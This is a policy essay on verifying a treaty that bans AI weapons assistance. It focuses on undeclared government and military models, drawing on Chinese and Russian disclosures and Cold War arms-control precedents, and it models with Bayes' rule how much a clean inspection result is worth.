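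Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were unreachable from abroad. Only about 10% explicitly blocked foreign visitors, and most of the other failures came from poor network links and fragmented infrastructure. Brussee also notes that Russia blocks foreign access to many government sites, and that the United States blocks some government and military sites for users in mainland China and Hong Kong.

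Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual procurement requests from their study because the material is sensitive and the requests are no longer online. A reader can't check a particular request without contacting them. This may not matter to an intelligence agency, which can keep its own copies. A treaty body that wanted to question China about a model would need to produce the original document, and China could dispute where the copy came from.

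### What Russia has disclosed

Outsiders know much less about Russia, and the most detailed recent account comes from one official, Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology. Sotak (2026) interviewed him for the newspaper Kommersant in *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*. More than 2,000 people in over 35 central command bodies can use a ministry system built on a large language model, according to Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026). The system searches laws and regulations, summarises them and drafts short briefings. The ministry first tried it on an open network, then installed it on a confidential one where staff can work with documents marked "for official use". The ministry plans to connect its own orders and manuals next.

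The confidential network also has a platform on which several AI agents work together. Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о режиме военно-технических экспериментов* (2026) explains that the ministry can test a new tool as a "military-technical experiment" when its rules don't yet allow normal adoption. The ministry can limit who uses the tool and give it its own section of the network. A treaty that covered only officially adopted systems could miss a model in such an experiment.

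In October, RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны рассказали о значении сервиса для военных нейросетей* (2026) described a new Russian Defense Ministry service for training military neural networks, so the ministry apparently wants to build models as well as use them.

This is thin evidence. The two Kommersant news items don't name the model the system is built on, and an assistant that looks up regulations is probably among the least sensitive things a defence ministry could disclose. The items also contain nothing about Russia's nuclear laboratories or intelligence services. They do show that officials in closed governments sometimes publicise their AI because they want credit for it.

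### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union is the best historical evidence for the asymmetry argument. It was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975. By then it was already expanding a secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

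Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but had little proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what people did inside them. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

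If the Soviet Union could conceal most of a programme that large for well over a decade, a closed government could surely conceal a few people fine-tuning a model on one server. But the convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet case tests only promises and voluntary declarations, where Tolvia has the advantage. It isn't evidence that inspections favour a closed state and, if anything, gives the open side a reason to insist on them.

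American openness also informed the Soviet side less than the argument assumes. President Nixon publicly ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were still running one until he toured their former sites in December 1991. Published information gives a rival an advantage only if the rival believes it, and officials who are used to deception at home may assume that foreign press releases are deceptive too.

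### Eisenhower's Open Skies offer

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's reaction that day as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He also objected that the plan left armaments as they were and even let them grow, when the right way to ease tension was to reduce them.

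Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who had led Soviet armies in the Second World War, that Zhukov would surely have paid many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that such photographs were valuable, but only in wartime. Eisenhower answered that the same knowledge would reassure both sides against a surprise attack in peacetime.

The offer gave both countries equal rights on paper, but the Soviet Union had more to lose because it kept more secret. Anyone could already learn a great deal about the United States from its newspapers and maps. The Soviet Union rejected the offer because it thought equal rights favoured the more open country, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the asymmetry argument.

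Refusing didn't preserve Soviet secrecy for long. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the country in 1956, and Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the incident, the fallout led to the cancellation of a Paris summit that was to discuss a possible arms control or test ban treaty. Khrushchev's point about fragments was still a good one, because the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe also applies to aerial photographs.

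### Chinese and American objections

China has made a similar objection in nuclear talks. Its diplomats have long held that transparency must not reduce any country's security, and that the states with the largest arsenals should disarm first. A small nuclear force survives partly because an enemy doesn't know where all of it is, so equal openness harms the weaker side more.

Officials in China have extended this worry to published data. Brussee cites a 2018 analysis on the website of the country's state-secrets authority arguing that big data blurs the boundary between confidential and non-confidential information. In 2022 China's cabinet told officials to prevent leaks from the combining of published facts. This reasoning implies that if two governments made identical declarations about their AI, the better-informed one would benefit more, because it has more satellite images to combine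 with the other's declaration, and more analysts and software to do so.

That is a fair reason to limit the detail in declarations and to use sealed fingerprints and pass-or-fail tests, but not to declare nothing. The United States also may not be the better-informed side on military AI, given how much its own agencies publish.

American sceptics think equal rules would favour China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. China is behind in the most capable models and the chips to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else. They add that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They would rather deny China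 chips, software and expertise than negotiate.

Their historical evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They say that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars but lacked the will to act, which is a failure of enforcement, not of knowledge. They also claim that American institutions ruled out cheating on Cold War treaties, but American law doesn't always bind the government that tightly. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. No court or agency stopped the government from leaving the three germ projects of 2001 out of its declarations.

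Their argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because counting such models reveals little about their use. But a ban on weapons assistance would also need tests of what each model does. The export controls they propose instead would do little against this danger. A PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s when the United States already restricted their export to China, and a ministry can fine-tune an open model on eight.

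### Possible remedies

Equal inspection rights are the obvious remedy, and Eisenhower's idea eventually led to a treaty that granted them. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989 for the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, as FAS's *Open Skies* recounts. The treaty, signed in 1992, required each country to accept a quota of flights and gave it a matching right to fly over others. It limited camera resolution and let every member obtain the images, so countries without spy satellites benefited too. The United States withdrew in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia followed in 2021.

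A matching quota of inspections would be less equal for AI than for aircraft. Chinese inspectors looking for an American weapons model could start from a Los Alamos press release, while American inspectors in China might use up most of a year's visits on the wrong buildings. A treaty could reduce this problem by making every state list its nuclear weapons laboratories, military cyber units and biodefence centres, since institutions with hundreds of staff are much harder to hide than files. States would have to list them whether or not they said the institutions had models, and inspectors would choose which ones to visit.

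Governments could also move in small reciprocal steps. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The measurements would help to verify treaty limits that neither government ratified until 1990. For AI, the United States and China might each name the main language model that their military cyber forces use, then run an agreed test on it. If one side stopped, the other would have taken only one unreciprocated step.

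Each side might offer its least interesting model, so they would first need to agree on which category of model to disclose. The United States also can't trade information it has already published, so a negotiator might even want agencies to announce less. Khrushchev's complaint about sequence still applies, since a state will resist disclosures that come with no restrictions on its rival. A ban on weapons assistance would at least restrict both sides' models as well as require information about them.

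The third remedy is to protect national technical means, which are the satellites, signals interception and other remote methods a state uses to check on another state. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. A similar promise for AI could stop a state from disguising a large data centre. The parties might extend it to published sources by agreeing not to withdraw procurement notices or research papers that were public when the AI treaty took effect.

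China would probably resist that extension, and a government could get around it by classifying more new documents from the start. The smaller models are on classified networks, where no state would promise to tolerate foreign hackers, and protecting satellites doesn't help find these models.

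## Whether undeclared government models make verification hollow

A defence ministry can fine-tune a model on a single server, and most of the rules that exist today would let it leave that model out of a declaration. Critics can therefore argue that verification of a ban on weapons assistance would be hollow, meaning that other states would learn almost nothing from it about what they need to know. The argument goes like this:

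1. Governments hold some of the models most able to give weapons assistance.
2. National declarations omit these models.
3. Outsiders can neither find nor test them.
4. So a clean declaration is no evidence that a state complies.

The conclusion follows only if the first three claims are true of the same models. This limits the argument, because the models that need the most hardware are also the easiest to find.

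### Are the claims true?

Most government AI has nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons hypothetical and narrow. It argues that this focus has crowded out discussion of the AI that militaries already use for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. A critic could add that government models are often worse than commercial ones, citing the official who got more done with Claude at home.

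Both points are fair, but they concern the typical government model, and the argument that verification is hollow depends on only a few exceptional ones. A nuclear laboratory that connects an ordinary model to its test records has something no company can sell. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos before the public could. So the argument holds for a handful of institutions in each country. That makes the problem more manageable, because a treaty could concentrate on weapons laboratories, cyber units and biodefence centres and mostly ignore chatbots used for routine paperwork.

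The claim that governments would leave military models out of their declarations is a prediction, because no ban exists yet. Treaty drafters could include these models, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention makes states declare their protective laboratories. But precedent supports the prediction. The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes defence, the American inventory excludes national security systems, and the White House accord binds only companies. If governments exempt military models again, the hollow verification will be their choice, since nothing about the technology requires the exemption.

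On finding and testing the models, Harack and colleagues conclude that, even on pessimistic assumptions, inspectors could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart plan for violators that spend billions of dollars on secret AI projects and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks. But Marova's weapons-related model needed only eight chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so Marova's eight would have cost about $250,000, which a defence ministry could pay from its office equipment budget.

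The argument is therefore strongest for a small model that becomes dangerous through secret data or tools and much weaker for a large secret project.

### How much a clean result is worth

The last step of the argument is about evidence, and a calculation shows how much depends on the exemption. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that Marova is using a model for banned weapons work. Call that a breach, even if the work takes place inside an exempt ministry. Suppose also that a compliant state always passes the check, and that a violator passes with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a breach after a clean result is

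$$P(\text{breach} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2q}{0.2q + 0.8}$$

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 states like Marova, of which 200 are violators and 800 comply:

| Chance that a violator passes | Violators that pass | Compliant states that pass | Chance of a breach after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, because its work is exempt | 190 | 800 | 19% |
| 50% | 100 | 800 | 11% |
| 20% | 40 | 800 | 5% |

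With the exemption, a whole verification cycle moves the rival's estimate only from 20% to 19%. That is still evidence, so "no evidence" overstates the case, but no government would change its defence plans over one percentage point.

Honest mistakes make the problem worse. If compliant states passed only 90% of the time, while violators took more care with their paperwork and passed 95% of the time, a clean result would raise the chance of a breach to 21%. This is a realistic worry because most of the American inventories that auditors checked contained errors.

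Repeating the check does not necessarily help. If a violator had an independent 50% chance of failing the check each year, five clean years would bring the rival's estimate below 1%. But an exemption protects the same model every year. If 190 of the 200 violators pass because of the exemption, the same 190 will pass next year, and the rival's estimate will still be 19% after five clean results.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence. If a check would catch half of all violators, some governments might decide not to cheat, which would lower the 20% before any inspection. An exemption removes this benefit for the work it covers. It could also do some harm by giving a government that wanted to hide banned work a good reason to move it into an exempt building.

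### What the ban is for

The discussion so far treats all breaches alike, but states could want a ban on AI weapons assistance for at least three reasons: to keep help from terrorists and criminals, to restrain state weapons programmes, and to reassure rivals. Leaving government models out of verification undermines these aims to very different degrees.

Terrorists and criminals mostly use public chatbots and open-weight models because those are the ones they can get. Outsiders can test these models without permission. A terrorist can't use a dangerous model on Marova's classified network unless someone steals it, leaks it or hands it over, so a declaration that covered only the three civilian models would still be useful.

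But government tools do leak. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the NSA. Within a month, the WannaCry attack had used one of them to spread to computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. A government model could leak in the same way, and other states would then have to deal with a model they had never tested. Baker and colleagues illustrate how one state's caution may achieve little if others are careless with the example of an insecurely developed AI system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Even if governments kept their models out of the declarations, they should at least accept a common standard for protecting the weights.

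Omitting government models makes verification almost useless for restraining state weapons programmes. The scientists in a secret programme would use the ministry's model, and putting several hundred test questions to Marova's public chatbot would reveal nothing about that model. The figure of 19% is relevant to this case.

The main reply is that an AI model is only one part of a weapons programme. A state that gets excellent advice on nerve agents still has to make them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors may detect that work. This reply is fairly strong for chemical weapons, and for nuclear weapons in states that have promised not to acquire them. It is weak for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and weaker still for cyberattacks, which leave no chemicals or uranium to find. If the ban lets the five recognised nuclear-weapon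 states keep their warhead models, leaving those models out of verification conceals nothing forbidden.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. A declaration that omits military models doesn't provide that confidence, because those are the models a rival worries about most. Rivals may also be more suspicious to begin with. If a government starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that its rival is violating the ban, a clean result that half of violators could have obtained only lowers that to 43%.

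Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that other states might take extreme preventive action if they thought American AI threatened their survival, so the United States could become safer by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to do so. Clean test results for commercial chatbots would do little to demonstrate this. Sharing them might help a bit, because the two governments would get used to exchanging data and answering each other's questions, but that benefit would come more from contact than from verification.

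The nuclear test ban of 1963 had a similar gap. It left out underground tests, which, as Daley points out, were the ones that would have needed intrusive checks. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because each side could detect most tests in the atmosphere from a distance, but it did little to restrain weapons design. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. Few people would call the treaty hollow, but nobody presented it as an end to testing. A ban on weapons assistance that exempted military models could likewise be worth having if governments described it as a rule for public and commercial models and didn't claim that it restrained their own weapons programmes.

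### Adequate verification

The hollowness argument can also prove too much. Inspectors could always miss a server, but if that possibility were enough to make verification worthless, verification of almost any arms treaty would be worthless by the same standard.

Arms controllers use a lower standard, usually called adequate or effective verification. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The IAEA uses a similar standard. It aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. Both standards allow for some uncertainty and small violations.

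Technical experts cannot set the standard alone. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a full test ban treated this as proof that nobody could verify one, while supporters stressed how difficult muffling a test was and what would happen to a state caught doing it. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, and thinks it will favor whoever can present every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

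To apply the standard to weapons assistance, the parties would have to decide which undeclared models are significant. Size is a poor guide, since Marova's model ran on eight chips. A better test would be whether the model gives a weapons team a capability the team could not otherwise get soon. The parties couldn't measure this for a model they hadn't seen, but they could presume that any undeclared model at a weapons laboratory or a military cyber unit meets the test.

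Timing is a harder problem. Daley warns that if inspectors detect a banned training run only after the state has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but no warning. By that measure, inspectors could not give warning of a job that takes 36 hours. But a state that has trained a model on dangerous pathogens still needs to grow the organism, test it and find a way to deliver it, which could take months or years. Other states might therefore have time to respond even if they learned of the model a year late. They might not have time if the model finds and exploits software flaws, because it may need only hours to do so.

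So adequate verification is at least conceivable for biological, chemical and nuclear assistance, but very unlikely for cyberattacks. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) argues that the problem of verifying AI makes enforcing rules on it fundamentally different from enforcing earlier rules on dual-use technology. That seems right for cyberattacks, but less so where a weapon still depends on laboratories and materials. Even there, somebody has to discover the model, and discovering a small one probably takes a whistleblower or a spy.

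Other states also need a way to respond to an unclear result. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat a refusal to co-operate as a procedural violation, or presume that it hides a real one, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. If Marova turned inspectors away, nobody would have to prove what was on the server. The presumption would sometimes be unfair, because states also refuse inspections to protect legitimate secrets. Graduated consequences would make it less harsh, and Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending access to the other side's markets.

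### Ways to narrow the gap

Governments that won't open their military models to full inspection could still accept something less. There are four main options, and they serve different aims:

| Measure | Terrorists and criminals | State programmes | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on transferring models, but not on having them | Helps most | No restraint on the owner | Little reassurance |
| Declaration that a model exists, without details | Little help | Makes hiding a model a breach | Some reassurance |
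| Confidential annex for a few cleared readers | Little help | Allows questions about purpose | Depends on trust in the readers |
| Duties on companies that supply governments | Helps if the duties include security | Covers bought models | Little, unless other states see the results |

There is precedent for a ban on transfers in the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids states to use these weapons or transfer them to anyone but does not forbid possession. An equivalent rule for AI would let Los Alamos keep its models but make it a breach to give one to a government or group that wanted help with a banned weapon. Military officials would find this far easier to accept than a ban on possession. Scher also counts measures against the spread of models as a source of assurance, because other states can be more confident that a rule is being followed if fewer actors can break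 it.

A ban on transferring model weights is weak because copying a file leaves little trace. It also would not cover theft, and Scher doubts that AI companies' security would withstand well-resourced states, so the ban would need a duty to guard the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) applies the non-proliferation idea to advanced chips, which inspectors can count. Chip controls would do less to slow a ministry that already has eight chips than a country that has none.

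An existence-only declaration, with one line per model, would reveal little, but a leak about an omitted model would then expose a breach. In the earlier example, suppose leaks and defectors would expose 30% of hidden models (also an invented figure). A violator would then pass 70% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance of a breach from 20% to 15%. This is a modest gain for a very small disclosure. But a violator could also declare the model and lie about its purpose, which inspectors could not check from a one-line entry.

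A confidential annex would contain more, such as the type of training data and the test results, for a small group of readers with security clearance. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already classify what they declare at three levels of secrecy. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a sensible rule for the annex's readers. The treaty's agency would keep declared training runs confidential unless it decided that one violated the treaty. It would then give every party enough information to judge for itself.

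The readers of an annex would have to understand the models as well as the secrets. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier attempt at expert contact that went badly. At a meeting on military AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign-policy officials. An annex exchanged between such delegations would be of little use to either side.

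One advantage of placing duties on suppliers is that companies are already subject to the law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a new American weapon must pass procurement standards, safety reviews and independent testing before it reaches the field, while AI has no equivalent rules. The Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made, and the framework would put independent examiners inside AI companies. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in Congress from the office of Representative Trahan, counts a developer's storage and use of a model, as well as its deployment, as possible sources of catastrophic risk. That wording could matter for models that a company has built but never released.

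A treaty could go further and require each company to test the version of a model it delivers to a ministry, then report the supply. The national authority could compare these reports with the ministry's entries, much as nuclear inspectors compare a shipper's records with the receiver's. If the software firm reported a sale and Marova's defence ministry listed no model, someone would have to explain the difference. The comparison would not reveal an open model that the ministry had downloaded, or any changes it made to the weights after delivery. The same government would also hold both sets of records, so a foreign state would gain nothing unless the treaty body could see them too.

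### Proposals that cover governments' own models

Few published proposals are designed with governments' own models in mind. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It is among the clearest on this point, because each state promises both to refrain from large training runs and to stop others from carrying them out. States would have 120 days to inventory their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Officials from the treaty's agency would get supervised access to the training data for monitored runs and could ask for copies of the model. A majority of a 15-member council could order a challenge inspection, so no great power could block one alone, whereas either the United States or China could do so under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

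The draft also avoids the problem of intent by having the agency assume that any unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer said. A ban on weapons assistance could borrow this rule and treat an undeclared model at a weapons laboratory as prohibited until the state showed otherwise. But the draft has the same lower limits on computing as the one by Scher and colleagues, so it would miss Marova's model too.

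*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests, among other rules, barring AI from helping "non-whitelisted users" in dual-use areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It adds that strong verification would be especially justified if military AI had no exemption. However, a government would put its own weapons scientists on the whitelist, and the rule would then restrain everyone except the state programme. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on the list, or at least by showing each other which institutions are on it.

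*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, Just Security, 2026) calls for constraints that states can verify, report and have independently audited. To cover a ministry's model, these constraints would have to bind the state as well as its companies, and the auditors would need access to a classified network. Wagman wants a pact that relies on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust between the United States and China. Warning signs work only if both sides can see them, and a fine-tuned model on a classified server gives none.

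The campaign for red lines has a gap that would be easier to close. Schwab and colleagues note that the debate around it mostly puts the burden on developers to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability before it reaches the market. A ministry's model never reaches the market, so this requirement would never apply to it. A treaty could fix this by applying the requirement before a model is first used, whether or not it is for sale.

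The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* examines government AI as a domestic American issue. Its title refers to the Senate's power to approve treaties and senior appointments. The paper follows an earlier proposal that government AI systems should be "law-following", and acknowledges that such systems could still exploit gaps in the law. For example, a law-following model at Los Alamos would help design warheads, because American law allows it. Legislative approval would at least mean that someone outside the agency knew about a major system before staff began using it. But a foreign government would learn of the system only if the legislature told it, and a small fine-tuned model might never count as a major deployment.
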